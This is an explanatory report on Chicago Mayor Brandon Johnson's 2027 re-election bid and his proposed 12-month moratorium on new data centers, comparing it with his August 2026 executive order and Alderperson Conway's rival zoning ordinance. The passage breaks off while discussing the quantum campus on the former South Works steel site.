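# Brandon Johnson's 2027 re-election campaign and the fight over data centers in Chicago

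## Johnson, the 2027 election and Chicago's data centers

Brandon Johnson has been mayor of Chicago since May 2023. On September 13, 2026, he announced that he would run for a second term in the February 23, 2027 election. Ten days later, he proposed a 12-month moratorium on building new data centers in the city and expanding existing ones. Data centers house the computers that store and process data for internet services and, increasingly, for artificial intelligence.

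The best-known interpretation of the proposal is in the title of an evening briefing that the political news site Talking Points Memo published the same day, *Chicago Mayor Bets on Political Potency Of Data Center Resistance* (2026). In this view, voters want someone to take on data centers, and Johnson, facing a crowded field, has chosen to do so.

The dates fit that reading only partly. Johnson had already signed an executive order on data centers on August 11, when it was still unclear whether he would run again, according to WTTW's report that day, *Johnson Calls for Temporary Moratorium on Data Centers*. The order followed an 18-month review by a city working group. *Chicago Mayor Signs City Executive Order Creating Enhanced Regulatory Review* (2026), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, traces that review to a 2024 City Council ordinance. The issue was therefore on the city's agenda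 well before the campaign began, though Johnson could still have made a bet by choosing when to push it.

(One date needs care. Talking Points Memo, writing on Wednesday, September 23, put the campaign kickoff on "last Sunday", which could mean September 20. The kickoff was on September 13: The TRiiBE's *Read Mayor Brandon Johnson’s full speech from his reelection campaign launch* (2026), which describes the crowd at the DuSable Black History Museum that Sunday, came out on September 14.)

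### Johnson's first term

Johnson taught in Chicago's public schools, worked as an organizer for the Chicago Teachers Union and won a seat on the Cook County Board of Commissioners before running for mayor. In the first round of the 2023 election, he came second to Paul Vallas, a former head of the school system whose platform was well to the right of Johnson's. The sitting mayor, Lori Lightfoot, came third and was eliminated. Johnson beat Vallas in the runoff that April. The teachers' union and several locals of the service workers' union SEIU paid for much of Johnson's campaign.

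Johnson secured that win on a promise to raise money from the wealthy and large companies and spend it on housing, mental health clinics, schools and youth jobs. He has struggled to raise the money. In March 2024 voters rejected the Bring Chicago Home referendum, which would have raised the tax on sales of property worth more than $1 million to pay for services for homeless people. That November the City Council voted unanimously against a $300 million increase in property taxes, which Johnson had promised as a candidate not to raise. In the autumn of 2025 he proposed a "head tax", a monthly charge on large companies for each employee. A majority of the council's 50 alderpersons rejected it. They wrote their own 2026 budget and passed it in December, and Johnson neither signed nor vetoed it.

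This defeat was unusual for a Chicago mayor, since earlier councils had mostly approved mayors' budgets with little resistance. It also matters for the data center proposal, which has to pass the same council.

According to WTTW News' *Mayor Brandon Johnson Launches Reelection Campaign, Vowing to ‘We Can’t Go Backward’* (2026), Johnson called the accomplishments of his first term considerable and said of the 2023 program, "Now we know it works". The article itself describes him as "battered by outside events and suffering from self-inflicted wounds" during the term. Johnson conceded that he would have to win again as an underdog, as he did the first time.

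Johnson is campaigning for 2027 on class and the cost of living. He told WTTW News that the race would set billionaires and the "corporate class" against the working class, at a time when rent, gas, healthcare and groceries are all getting more expensive. His promises include more mental health clinics and new uses for closed school buildings. He described the race to The TRiiBE, a Chicago outlet that covers the city's Black communities, as "billionaires versus Brandon and Brandon's coalition". Data centers fit this message because some of the richest companies in the world are behind the building boom, and Johnson mentions higher utility bills alongside pollution as a harm.

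### How the election works, and who is running

Chicago elects its mayor on a nonpartisan ballot. A candidate needs more than half the votes to win on February 23. If nobody gets a majority, the top two candidates meet in a runoff on April 6. The winner takes office on May 17. These rules and dates appear in Vote Clock's *Chicago Mayor Candidates 2027* (2026), a guide that draws on documents from the city's Board of Election Commissioners.

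With a dozen or more names on the ballot, no candidate is likely to win a majority in February's first round, so Johnson's practical goal is to finish in the top two. He would need a majority only in the runoff. An issue that motivates a committed minority of voters therefore helps him more in the first round than in the runoff.

The state legislature requires mayoral candidates to collect 12,500 valid signatures from Chicago voters to get on the ballot. According to WTTW, a voter may sign for only one candidate in each race, and Illinois law gives election officials no guidance on how to check the signatures. Any Chicago voter can object to a candidate's petitions, and an electoral board hears the objection and can remove the candidate from the ballot.

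Talking Points Memo had counted at least 14 declared candidates in September and expected the number to fall after the filing deadline in late October. Instead 16 people filed, Johnson included. The main challengers are these:

- Alexi Giannoulias, the Illinois secretary of state, whom local coverage treats as the front-runner. Giannoulias has promised to hire 1,000 more police officers and has said he is prepared to close schools with too few students.
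- Susana Mendoza, the outgoing state comptroller, the official who pays Illinois's bills.
- Mike Quigley, a member of the US House of Representatives.
- George Cardenas, a former alderperson who now sits on the Cook County Board of Review, which hears appeals over property tax assessments.
- Maria Pappas, the Cook County treasurer, who was not yet among the seven major challengers that WTTW News listed on the day Johnson announced.
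- Willie Wilson, a businessman who has run for mayor several times before.

Matt Brewer, a former chair of the Chicago Housing Authority, and the lobbyist John Kelly also filed, as did Danielle Carter-Walters of the conservative group Chicago Flips Red. The other six are Lisa Nee, William J. Quinlan, John Kitover, Joe Holberg, Zoe X. Ma and Jessica Maronto.

Johnson's old coalition has not held together. Giannoulias filed with the endorsement of much of Chicago's organized labor, according to WTTW News' *Johnson Makes Bid for Chicago Mayor Official By Filing Thousands of Signatures* (2026). His labor supporters include SEIU locals, which broke with Johnson in October amid a split with the teachers' union.

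### The challenge to Johnson's petitions

Johnson is not yet certain to be on the ballot because he faces a serious objection to his candidacy. Objections are routine in Chicago, though, and as of November 9 they were pending against 12 of the 16 candidates, including Giannoulias, Mendoza, Quigley and Pappas.

Rickey Hendon, a former state senator, filed the challenge on behalf of Wilson. The most detailed account of the case comes from Focal News, a local site whose articles on it have no byline, so the exact figures deserve some caution. In *Chicago Mayor Brandon Johnson Faces Ballot Challenge as Petition Reviews Continue* (2026), the site reported that Johnson had filed nearly 32,000 signatures (he had told reporters 33,000) and that Hendon's team of 20 had challenged more than 25,000 of them. Hendon cited photocopied signatures, missing addresses and signers who live outside the city.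 Some of the sheets were for a different candidate, City Treasurer Melissa Conyears-Ervin.

By November 23, election officers had recommended throwing out more than 6,100 signatures and had sent another 8,600 back for further review. The first phase of the review had ended by December 4 and left Johnson a few thousand signatures above the minimum, according to Focal News' *Mayor Johnson's Ballot Fate Hinges on Second Round of Petition Review* (2026). In the second phase, still to come, officials check whether each petition circulator gave a valid address and whether a notary witnessed the sheets. Either defect can invalidate a whole sheet, so a margin of a few thousand is less safe than it sounds. Hendon's side says the second phase could push Johnson under 12,500. Johnson called the effort "silly".

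Johnson seems likely to survive the challenge to his petitions. If the count fell short, his campaign could still collect affidavits from signers to restore disputed signatures. The Board of Elections says it has never removed an incumbent mayor from the ballot, and Richard M. Daley survived a similar challenge in 2007. The challenge to Johnson was still unresolved on December 6, when the ballot-access specialist Richard Winger posted *Chicago Mayor Brandon Johnson Petition Validity Still Unsettled* (2026). The Board must certify the names by December 17, and early voting starts on January 14. A candidate who loses a petition fight can still run as a write-in, though very few win that way.

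### What a data center is, and what Chicago has

Most data centers have similar equipment: rows of servers in cabinets, a heavy electrical supply, cooling systems, and backup generators, usually diesel, for when the grid fails. Email, bank transfers, streaming video and hospital records all run through these buildings, and did long before the debate over AI.

AI has raised demand for data centers because companies need computing power both to train models and to run them. To train a large model, a company runs vast amounts of text, images or other data through thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, adjusting the model as it goes. The finished model then requires new computation for every question a user asks. AI chips also use much more electricity than ordinary servers. A conventional server cabinet draws about 10 kilowatts, while one packed with recent AI chips can draw more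 than 100. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, so data centers need more cooling as they add computing power.

Downtown data centers affect the surrounding area very differently from hyperscale ones. Chicago's best-known downtown data center is at 350 East Cermak Road, a little south of the central business district, in a former printing plant that produced Sears catalogs. Its main appeal is its location. Many network companies' fiber-optic lines meet there, and tenants such as trading firms rent space to keep their machines close to those lines.

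A hyperscale data center is a very large one that companies use to train and run AI. Often a single technology company takes the whole site, choosing it mainly for land and power rather than for the neighborhood. In September, the city council of Mattoon, in central Illinois, passed a moratorium on data centers over 21,780 square feet, about half an acre. The city's *City Council Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026) notes that this is small next to hyperscale projects, which can cover hundreds of acres. The biggest sites draw hundreds of megawatts of electricity, as much as a fair-sized city.

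No hyperscale data center operated in Chicago as of August 2026, and hundreds of empty acres are hard to find inside the city. So the local dispute is about smaller buildings than the ones that dominate the national news, and about what developers might try to build next. The region's larger clusters are in suburbs such as Elk Grove Village, where Chicago ordinances don't apply.

Chicago reportedly has 39 active data centers. The figure comes from Talking Points Memo's summary of Mendoza's case against the moratorium, which is that a ban on new construction ignores the data centers already in the city. Because the number comes from a candidate's argument and depends on how one distinguishes a data center from a company's large server room, it is better evidence that Chicago has an established industry than an exact count.

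### What the mayor can order and what the council must pass

A Chicago mayor can act alone through executive orders, which the Chicago City Clerk's *Executive Orders* defines as "official directives or commands from the Mayor to agencies in the executive branch", generally about how to carry out or enforce existing rules. Because city departments issue permits and send inspectors, an order telling them to ask harder questions can slow a project considerably. But it cannot create a new prohibition. The order Johnson signed in August told departments to scrutinize data centers more closely, but it "does not cap or ban new construction", Sheridan reported in the Chicago Tribune article *Chicago Mayor Brandon Johnson signs data center order*.

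A moratorium requires an ordinance passed by the City Council. On September 23, Johnson announced a proposed ordinance, backed by a handful of alderpersons. Talking Points Memo wrote that he had "announced" a citywide moratorium, which sounds as if construction stopped that day. WTTW News' *Johnson Calls for Temporary Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) had already reported in August that a moratorium would need council approval.

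If all 50 alderpersons vote, passing an ordinance takes 26 votes, and overriding a mayoral veto takes 34. In 2025 Johnson vetoed an ordinance that would have let police declare curfews for teenagers at short notice, and its supporters could not find the votes to override the veto. But the veto power doesn't help a mayor get a measure through the council, as the head tax showed.

The council also votes on individual projects. A large or complex development in Chicago usually needs its own zoning approval from the council, which the city calls a planned development. Alderpersons have long deferred to the colleague whose ward the project is in, so one member can often block a data center there or get it approved. A moratorium would take that choice away from all 50 alderpersons for a year, including any who want the construction jobs and tax revenue.

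In 2024, all but one alderperson voted for a measure to encourage data centers to come to Chicago. WTTW recalled that vote on the day of the August order, describing the politics as "very different today" but saying it was not clear what the council would do. All 50 council seats are also on the ballot on February 23.

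## Johnson's position: pause construction while the city writes rules

Johnson wants the City Council to stop new data centers for a year while city departments write permanent rules for them. He argues that Chicago's current rules are older than the modern industry and that the city should have better ones before more data centers go up. He made this case in an executive order he signed in August and an ordinance he proposed in September.

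### The 2024 ordinance

Johnson's office first fought over data centers in 2024, in a dispute about city contracts. Gilbert Villegas, the 36th Ward alderperson, wanted to bring more data centers to Chicago. Most of the local boom was happening in suburbs near O'Hare Airport, where land is cheaper. The city had 29% of the metro area's people but only 21% of its data center capacity. Villegas proposed that 8% of the city's new spending on data go to vendors that stored the information in Chicago. He predicted that the resulting construction could one day bring in $50 million to $100 million a year in property taxes. The figures come from a Crain's article that Capitol Fax, a blog on Illinois politics, excerpted that September. Villegas also expected construction jobs on the South and West Sides, which have plenty of the open land that data centers need, according to Axios' *Chicago city leaders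 fight over local data storage* (2024).

Before a committee vote on the proposal in July 2024, Johnson's lobbying staff pressed alderpersons to vote no, and the administration told the committee that it still had concerns after several amendments. Villegas then reduced the incentive. He said the mayor's team was "neutral" by September, and the council later passed the ordinance with one vote against.

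So Johnson can claim that he never championed the effort to attract data centers, but claiming more would be a stretch. The Chicagoland Chamber of Commerce also opposed the ordinance, because it wanted data centers and thought that rules on where to store data would give the industry "a reason to cross Chicago off their list". Brad Tietz, who argued the chamber's case to the committee, now speaks for the Data Center Coalition, the industry group fighting Johnson's moratorium. Capitol Fax's excerpts do not explain the administration's own concerns, which may have had more to do with the cost of city contracts than with pollution or electricity.

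The final ordinance required vendors to keep the city's data within the United States, offered a small incentive in city contracts, and set up a working group on data centers, according to a presentation that Jared Patton of the city's Department of Environment gave to suburban officials a year later (*Sustainable Data Centers Working Group*, 2025). The incentive was a bidding advantage for vendors that stored city data locally. While the measure was still before the council, the law firm DLA Piper (2024) wrote that the working group was a response to environmental activists.

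Johnson now cites the findings of this same working group. The main official document in favor of regulating data centers came out of an ordinance that the council passed to bring them to Chicago.

### The working group's findings

The city's departments of Environment, Law, Planning and Development, Public Health, and Technology and Innovation formed the core of the Sustainable Data Centers Working Group and brought in outside experts as needed. According to Sheridan, environmental activists and data center executives also took part. Patton's slides list the group's goals as reducing noise and air pollution for residents, limiting increases in electricity prices, and keeping the city on track to meet its clean energy targets. The slides also include the goal of supporting projects that bring Chicago some environmental, economic or social benefit.

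By September 2025 the group had preliminarily found that the city had few regulations for data centers and that "urban data centers are different", presumably from the giant rural campuses in the national news. The main local problems were air pollution from diesel backup generators and noise from the generators and cooling equipment. The effects on the energy system were significant but went "beyond the City". Patton's slides also described some data centers as "doing great things".

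The working group met monthly from January 2025 through June 2026, according to the city's web page on the project, which Sawyer copied to an online discussion group (*City of Chicago Sustainable Data Center Working Group report*, 2026). The working group heard from utilities, industry experts, environmental organizations and other government agencies, and looked at what other places had done. In July 2026 it sent its final report to two council committees, one on economic development and one on the environment.

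The report was about seven months late. The ordinance, as DLA Piper described it in 2024, called for recommendations by December 1, 2025, and Patton's schedule in September 2025 still ended with a presentation that December. The delay is an awkward precedent for Johnson's proposal to have permanent rules ready within a 12-month pause, though drafting should go faster now that the research exists.

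The report recommended a comprehensive set of policies for data centers, according to Greenberg Traurig. DLA Piper's *Chicago Executive Order establishes timeline for additional data center regulation* (2026) calls the proposed changes "sweeping" and names cooling noise, air pollution and possible costs to the public as the main concerns. Neither firm mentions a recommendation to halt construction in the meantime. The moratorium appears to be Johnson's addition, which city officials have explained as a way to carry out the report. In a WTTW interview two days after the order, available as WHYY's *What sustainable data center development could look like in Chicago*, one official said the mayor had called for the pause so the city could evaluate new regulations and bring them to the council.

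### What the August order does

Johnson signed Executive Order 2026-5 on August 11. The Chicago City Clerk's register lists it as "Protecting Chicagoans' Clean Water, Clean Air, Energy Affordability, And Quality of Life". It took effect on publication and has four operative sections.

The first deals with air pollution, mostly from diesel generators. A big data center may have dozens of them, and their exhaust contains fine soot, nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide. The city already issues air pollution control permits for such equipment, and the order tells the chief sustainability officer, Angela Tovar, to attach new conditions to them. Tovar also runs the Department of Environment, which is why she is responsible for so much of the order. Greenberg Traurig and DLA Piper describe the new conditions as mandatory. Foley & Lardner's *Chicago Mayor Brandon Johnson Signs Protecting Chicagoans’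 Clean Water, Clean Air* says only that the chief sustainability officer "may" impose them.

The new conditions also apply to existing data centers. Their operators have to apply for a certificate of operation each year, and they will have to show that they comply with the conditions when they apply.

The second section requires Tovar to review how the city's noise law applies to stationary machinery at data centers, such as cooling units and generators, and then publish rules for enforcing it.

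The third section changes how the city reviews planned developments that include a data center. When a developer applies for one, the Department of Planning and Development must notify the four departments that oversee buildings, water, the environment, and business licensing and consumer protection. Those departments have 60 days to recommend conditions in writing, unless they and the planning department agree on a different period. The review must cover electricity demand, water use, backup power, air emissions, noise, traffic, emergency services and the effect on neighboring communities. It must also cover "cumulative" environmental impacts, meaning what the project would add to the pollution a neighborhood already has.

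The planning department must then include every condition the other departments identify in the ordinance it sends to the council. For example, a water official who thinks a cooling system would use too much water can have a limit written into the draft. The council could presumably still remove such conditions, since an executive order binds only the mayor's departments.

Johnson designed this review as a stopgap that lapses automatically when a moratorium takes effect. The mayor's office said in an August press release, which the Chicago Defender published in full as *Chicago Mayor Johnson calls for data center moratorium*, that the order's interim review would then "give way to the Council's legislative action". This works if the moratorium stops every project. If it exempted projects already under way, those projects could face a lighter review than they do now, unless the council wrote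 a replacement into the ordinance.

The fourth section creates the Data Centers Task Force to turn the working group's recommendations into law. Tovar and the mayor's chief of policy lead it, with representatives from five departments: Buildings, Environment, Planning and Development, Technology and Innovation, and Water Management. Public Health was part of the working group but is not one of the five, although the task force can include other city staff. The task force must draft amendments to the Municipal Code and detailed rules on permits, licensing, zoning, pollution controls and what data centers must report to the city. It must also take advice from residents and experts.

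Johnson called all this the "strictest, most robust regulatory safeguards" on data centers in any American city, according to Inside Climate News' *Chicago Mayor Seeks to Curb Health and Environmental Impacts of Data Centers*. That claim is hard to accept, because Monterey Park, California, had voted in June to ban data centers outright, according to the same article, and Johnson's order limits neither their number nor their size. He might reasonably have meant that few cities impose so many kinds of review, but whether that is true depends on rules that Tovar had yet to write.

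### The deadlines, and the election in between

The order sets three time limits, and the law firms disagree about the first. DLA Piper treats the 60-day consultation as a single deadline of about October 10, by which the four departments had to supply conditions for all future projects. Greenberg Traurig and Foley & Lardner describe a separate 60-day period for each application. The second reading makes more sense, because the planning department sends its notices only when a developer applies. If they are right, the city had no general October deadline.

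Under the second deadline, Tovar had 90 days, until about November 9, to publish the air and noise rules after giving public notice. It is unclear whether the rules came out on time. The order allows Johnson to extend the deadline, so a delay would not necessarily violate it. Johnson has since signed three more executive orders, on city purchasing, services for older residents and a public market, none of which concerns data centers.

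These rules are the part of Johnson's program that could change conditions for people living near a data center without a council vote. In August DLA Piper noted that the city had not yet announced the permit conditions. Until it does, operators know that stricter limits are coming but not what new equipment they will need, and residents don't know what standards the city has promised to enforce.

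The task force's deadline is March 15, 2027, though Johnson can approve a later date if it fits the timing of any moratorium. The first round of the mayoral election is on February 23, so most voters will choose between Johnson and his rivals before seeing the rules that the pause is meant to allow time to write. The draft could arrive before the April 6 runoff, but Johnson may no longer be a candidate by then.

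Talking Points Memo reported that some of Johnson's opponents say he is buying time for his campaign. The timing is consistent with that but doesn't prove it, since seven months is a fairly ordinary time for several departments to draft zoning, licensing and pollution rules. An earlier deadline would have drawn complaints that the mayor was rushing the rules out for the election.

The task force reports to the mayor, who must then take its proposals to the council. The current term ends in mid-May, about two months after the report is due. Unless the council moves very quickly, the mayor and alderpersons elected in 2027 will decide on the permanent rules, so Johnson needs to win re-election to be sure of finishing the process.

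### The moratorium ordinance

In the August order, Johnson could only ask the council for a moratorium. He wanted it to be "narrowly tailored" and "time-limited", but the order gave no length. The September 23 proposal set the length at 12 months. It would stop the development of new data centers and the "material expansion" of existing ones.

Johnson introduced the moratorium with Alderpersons Maria Hadden, Leni Manaa-Hoppenworth and Lamont Robinson, according to Talamonti (2026) in *Illinois Quick Hits*. Hadden is his most useful ally of the three because she chairs the council's environmental committee and had her own data center bill before Johnson signed his order. Her July bill would require data centers to disclose how much energy and water they use, and she told reporters in August that it "works with" the mayor's order. Johnson wanted the zoning and environment committees to consider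 the moratorium together, but another alderperson had it sent to the Rules Committee.

Kaufmann (2026) reported in *Chicago mayor proposes 12-month moratorium on new data centers* that the pause would give the task force time to study effects on air, water and energy use. Neither Kaufmann nor Talamonti says how the ordinance defines a data center, what it counts as a material expansion or how it treats projects already under way. In August, Greenberg Traurig had pointed to the same gaps in the order. How much the moratorium would stop depends on those details.

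An ordinance has to define a data center, and existing counts of Chicago's data centers vary widely. The city counts 39, the figure Mendoza has used against Johnson. Most of those are either a single company's private facility or a building that rents space to many customers, and most are in or near downtown. Axios put the number at 94 in 2024, and Capitol Fax editor Rich Miller found 50 on an industry map the same month. Closures don't explain the gap. The counts probably differ over whether to include company server rooms and whether several operators in one building count once or several times. A broad definition might require a hospital to ask whether it could add a room of servers, while a narrow one might let a developer describe a project in a way that avoids the ban.

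"Material expansion" is even harder to define. Floor area, the obvious measure and the one Mattoon used for its own moratorium, would miss equipment upgrades. A cabinet of recent AI chips can draw ten times as much electricity as an ordinary one, so the owner of an existing building could greatly increase its demand for power and cooling without adding a square foot. If Johnson's concern is electricity and water, a limit based on power would work better, but it would also interfere more with routine upgrades. Talking Points Memo described the ordinance as blocking "any new construction or expansion", which omits the word "material" and makes the proposal sound stricter than it is.

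A pause could also delay projects that developers have already begun. One would turn the lower half of 300 West Adams Street, a 12-story landmark office building downtown, into a data center. The staff of the city's landmarks commission cleared it at an initial review in early August, WTTW News reported. Demand for downtown offices has not recovered since the pandemic, and owners of historic buildings need other uses for the space. A year's delay could be costly for a project like this, which is smaller than the giant AI campuses most people have in mind when they oppose data centers. In 2025 a developer proposed a hyperscale data center, which is closer to that description, for the Illinois Quantum and Microelectronics Park, a research and industrial site on the Southeast Side.

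Developers with money already in a project are also the most likely to sue. When reporters asked whether his administration had assessed that risk, Johnson said his team constantly considers how its policies would stand up to legal challenges, according to *Proposed Chicago data center pause has taxpayer implications* (Talamonti, 2026). The phrase "narrowly tailored" in the August order, a legal term for a restriction that goes no further than its purpose requires, may be part of that preparation.

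### One project under three sets of rules

Suppose a developer buys an empty store on a commercial street and plans to fill it with servers, put cooling units on the roof and install diesel generators at the back.

Under Chicago's ordinary zoning, the developer can probably go ahead. Data centers can open in most commercial areas without special permission from city officials, according to city records that WTTW News cited. The developer still needs the usual permits, including one for the generators' emissions, but nobody at City Hall has to decide whether a data center is a good use of the site. The City Council doesn't have to vote, and the local alderperson may have little say.

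The August order changes less for this project than its publicity suggested. Once the city writes the new rules, the generators will face stricter permit conditions and the cooling units will have to meet noise rules. The zoning doesn't change. The 60-day review by four departments doesn't apply either, because it covers only planned developments, and this project is too small and simple to need approval as one. If the developer wanted to clear a whole block for a much larger building, the project might well become a planned development. The departments would then examine its electricity and water use and write their conditions into the ordinance, and the council would vote on it.

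The order's toughest review therefore applies to projects that already needed the council's consent. It does not close the main gap Johnson complains about, which is that many data centers need no such consent.

A moratorium would close that gap for a year. If converting a store counts as new development, the developer could not proceed, whatever the project's size. The order's air and noise sections would still apply to existing data centers. After the 12 months, the developer would be subject to whatever permanent rules the council had adopted, or to the old zoning if it had adopted none.

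Johnson cannot change the zoning code by himself, which is the best practical reason for him to seek an ordinance as well as an order. But this is not a reason to prefer a moratorium to other laws the council could pass, such as Alderperson Bill Conway's rival proposal to add zoning requirements and reviews immediately.

### Johnson's reasons for a pause

Johnson's main argument is that the city should write its rules before it approves new data centers. Tovar told Inside Climate News that "our current policies do not reflect the realities of modern data centers", which use more resources than older ones. The mayor's office said in its August release that without a pause, projects would go ahead under an outdated framework while the city was replacing it.

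The argument for a pause has merit, but it is stronger for some problems than for others. The city can tighten limits on an existing data center's generators through the yearly certificate and enforce noise rules against machinery that is already running, so it could still correct these problems if it took a year to write the rules. A building's location, size, grid connection and, to a large extent, type of cooling system are difficult and expensive for the city to change once a developer has spent heavily on them. A pause is most useful for these decisions, which are also the ones current zoning gives officials the least control over.

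A pause would also keep developers from rushing to apply before stricter rules take effect. Johnson has not emphasized this point much in public, perhaps because Chicago has not received a large number of applications. But it is a common justification for temporary building bans, and probably the strongest argument against letting construction continue while the city writes its rules.

Johnson often mentions water in his remarks. He signed the order at Northerly Island, a park on Lake Michigan. When reporters asked whether the order could hurt business, he said protecting the city's access to the Great Lakes came first, Sheridan reported. "Development cannot happen at the expense of working people," he added. The lake supplies the city's drinking water, and few voters need persuading that it is worth protecting, regardless of how much water Chicago's data centers actually take from it.

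Johnson's third concern, electricity bills, suits his campaign best, but it is the one a city moratorium can do the least about. He said in August that Chicago would not let unchecked development "drive up energy costs". Sarah Moskowitz, who leads the Citizens Utility Board, a consumer group, told alderpersons at the July hearing on the working group's report that data centers had already raised bills. But Chicago buys its power from a regional market, and most of the region's data centers are outside the city. A data center built in Elk Grove Village instead of on the South Side would still draw on the same grid.

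Johnson's administration is also seeking state and regional action, which could do more for household bills than a local pause. Patton's slides listed proposed state legislation and a coalition of cities that deals with PJM, the regional grid operator, as ways for Chicago to work with others. At the signing in August, Johnson urged state lawmakers to pass the POWER Act, a bill that would make data centers pay for their own renewable power and report their water use. The city is also taking part in an investigation by the Illinois Commerce Commission, which regulates utilities, into how to protect customers from the costs.

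Johnson tells people who worry about jobs and investment that he wants both. "Chicago is open for business, but we are not for sale," he said when he announced the ordinance. The slogan suits a campaign against billionaires, but he had been making the point more mildly since August, when he called Chicago "a tech hub that embraces innovation" and welcomed the jobs that data centers create. The August release also describes data centers as part of the city's "innovation economy." Johnson's formal position is that the city should set terms for the industry and then let it grow, though his speeches sometimes sound more hostile.

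### Who supports him

Environmental groups quickly supported the order. Iyana Simba, who handles city policy for the Illinois Environmental Council, said in the mayor's press release that the group was "excited to see the City taking action". C40 Cities, an international network of mayors working on climate change, praised Johnson for acting on a pact that Chicago and 40 other cities joined in June, committing to cleaner energy and lower costs as data centers expand. Both statements come from the press release, which the Chicago Defender reprinted, so they show who publicly supported the mayor but not what reservations they had.

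The neighborhood groups that Inside Climate News interviewed were supportive too, and more specific about what they wanted. Several work on the South and Southwest Sides, where residents have lived with industrial pollution for generations and worry that diesel exhaust will add to it. Katia Balba of the Alliance of the Southeast called the order a good start. She wanted a full moratorium, along with details on how the city would deal with pollution, power failures and utility costs. Oscar Sanchez of the Southeast Environmental Task Force was most concerned about outages, as data centers add demand to a grid that already struggles in heavy storms. (Tornadoes and power cuts hit the Chicago area around the time of the announcement, which can't have made the worry seem abstract.)

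Anthony Moser, president of Neighbors for Environmental Justice, was glad that the city was taking air pollution seriously but doubted that it would enforce new rules. He argued in a 2023 report that Chicago failed to hold businesses to its existing environmental laws. He said the city has "no larger strategy for dealing with businesses that are systematically out of compliance". A 12-month pause would give Johnson's departments time to write better standards, but Moser wanted to know what would happen to a data center that broke them.

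## Critics who say the pause does too little

Some of Johnson's critics share his worries about data centers but think a 12-month pause is not enough. Alderperson Bill Conway wants the council to skip the pause and pass binding rules now. Residents of the Southeast Side want Johnson to stop a quantum computing campus there, and it isn't clear that his moratorium would affect it.

### Conway's ordinance

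Conway represents the 34th Ward, which includes part of downtown, where most of Chicago's existing data centers are. His ordinance would zone data centers as planned developments, according to WTTW News' *Energy Benchmarks, Possible Moratorium Among the Topics Driving Chicago’s Data Center Discussion* (2026). Each project would then need a public hearing at the Chicago Plan Commission, review by the council's zoning committee, and a vote of the full council. Developers can now build data centers "by right", without those steps, in most commercial areas.

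Kaufmann adds that the ordinance would immediately subject data centers to community and environmental reviews. It is unclear who would carry out the environmental review or what a project would have to show to pass it.

The developer who wants to fill an empty store with servers would therefore need a council vote. The project would also go through the four-department review in Johnson's August order. Conway's plan rivals Johnson's, but it would extend the mayor's review from a few large projects to nearly every new data center in the city.

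| | Johnson's moratorium | Conway's ordinance |
|---|---|---|
| What it stops | New data centers and material expansions | Nothing outright, but developers lose the right to build without council approval |
| Which projects | Data centers over 1,000 square feet that use more than 20% of their floor space for servers | Data centers in general, with no reported minimum size |
| When it starts | Once the council passes it | Once the council passes it |
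| How long it lasts | 12 months | No reported end date |
| Who decides on a new project | Nobody, until the year is over | The council, after a public review |
| Where it stood in late September | Rules Committee | Rules Committee |

The moratorium's size limits, as reported by WTTW News, partly settle what counts as a data center. A thousand square feet is about the size of a small apartment, so the pause would cover far more than the giant AI sites. The 20% test would probably exempt a hospital that adds a server room.

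### Is Conway's plan faster?

Conway opposes the moratorium mostly because it could cause delay. He said in a statement that it "risks months if not years of debate and litigation", while data centers keep building and polluting "with zero community input". CBS News' *Chicago Mayor Brandon Johnson seeking data center moratorium* likewise presents the dispute as between a mayor who wants a year to plan and an alderperson who wants to move faster.

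Conway is right that a moratorium does nothing until it passes. Developers can keep using the old zoning while the council debates, and the more the council dislikes Johnson, the longer that could take. But Conway's ordinance has the same problem. Alderpersons sent both measures to the Rules Committee, where Chicago legislation often stalls, so his ordinance wouldn't take effect "immediately" either; he would first need to find 26 votes.

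He may find them more easily than Johnson will. On September 23, the day Johnson introduced the moratorium, the council voted to end data centers' exemption from the city's energy benchmarking law, which makes owners of large buildings report their energy use. The change is meant to show how efficiently data centers use power and how much water they take. Maria Hadden had proposed a similar disclosure rule only in July. This suggests that alderpersons will act quickly on a narrow measure, though a reporting requirement is much easier to support than a measure that could block construction.

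The litigation argument is harder to judge. A developer whom the city forbids to build for a year has a more obvious grievance than one who has to attend hearings and ask for a vote. Still, a developer who loses the right to build on land already bought might sue over Conway's ordinance too. (Other cities' experience with pauses and lawsuits is a better guide than either man's prediction.)

Conway complains about pollution and utility bills, but his plan to review new projects does nothing about data centers that are already running, which cause the pollution and add to demand for power now. Johnson's August order does more about those data centers because it lets the city attach new conditions to existing generators.

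The two ordinances also have different weaknesses. Conway's would have the council judge each project before the task force has finished its rules on noise, water and power. The council usually defers to the local member, so an alderperson who wanted the tax revenue could probably get a data center approved without strict conditions. Johnson's moratorium would prevent that for 12 months, but if the council adopted nothing permanent in that time, developers could then build by right again, whereas Conway's requirement would still be in force.

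Johnson's plan is stronger during the first year, and Conway's is stronger afterward. The council could pass both, and a pause followed by mandatory council approval would address most of each man's objections to the other's proposal. But passing both would require two fights, and the council has so far been reluctant to take on either.

Johnson does not appear to have answered Conway directly. His closest reply is the argument he had been making since August, that new projects should not go ahead while the city writes its rules. Tovar made the same argument to WTTW News after both ordinances had gone to the Rules Committee, saying the city had a chance to "course-correct". Neither has explained why the council should wait to adopt the rule Conway has already drafted.

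Conway is not among the 16 people who filed to run for mayor, so he is not competing with Johnson for that office. His council seat is also up in February, but it is unclear whether he is seeking another term. He might well benefit from taking on a popular issue, as Johnson might.

### The campus on the old steel mill site

The other critics live near the former U.S. Steel South Works, a mill on Lake Michigan in the South Chicago neighborhood. It closed in 1992, and plans to redevelop the land have since been proposed and dropped. Two overlapping projects now use the site, and news reports often treat them as one.

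The first is the Illinois Quantum and Microelectronics Park, under construction on the southern part. Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to work on certain problems that ordinary computers handle badly, such as simulating molecules. Moreno writes in *What to Know About the Illinois Quantum and Microelectronics Park* that the site is expected to house what its developers call the first "utility-scale" quantum computer, meaning one large enough for practical work. The second is Quantum Shore, the developer Related Midwest's plan for the whole site, including the park.

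The park is much smaller than the whole site. It covers 128 acres, according to a letter from its chief executive, Harley Johnson, quoted in *Locals rally against Chicago quantum park; company commits to no data center* (Reed, 2026). The zoning law for the whole site, *PD 1599* (City of Chicago, 2024), covers about 416 acres, not counting streets. *Southeast Side residents demand investment over quantum campus* (Austin, 2026) gives the park's size as 440 acres, which must be a figure for the whole site.

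The reported costs are confusing for the same reason. WTTW News calls the park a $1 billion project, while City Bureau, a nonprofit newsroom in Chicago, puts the cost of Quantum Shore at $9 billion. *South Side Residents Press Johnson to Halt Quantum Campus* (Blaisdell, 2026) explicitly gives the $9 billion figure for the park, but it makes more sense as the cost of the larger development.

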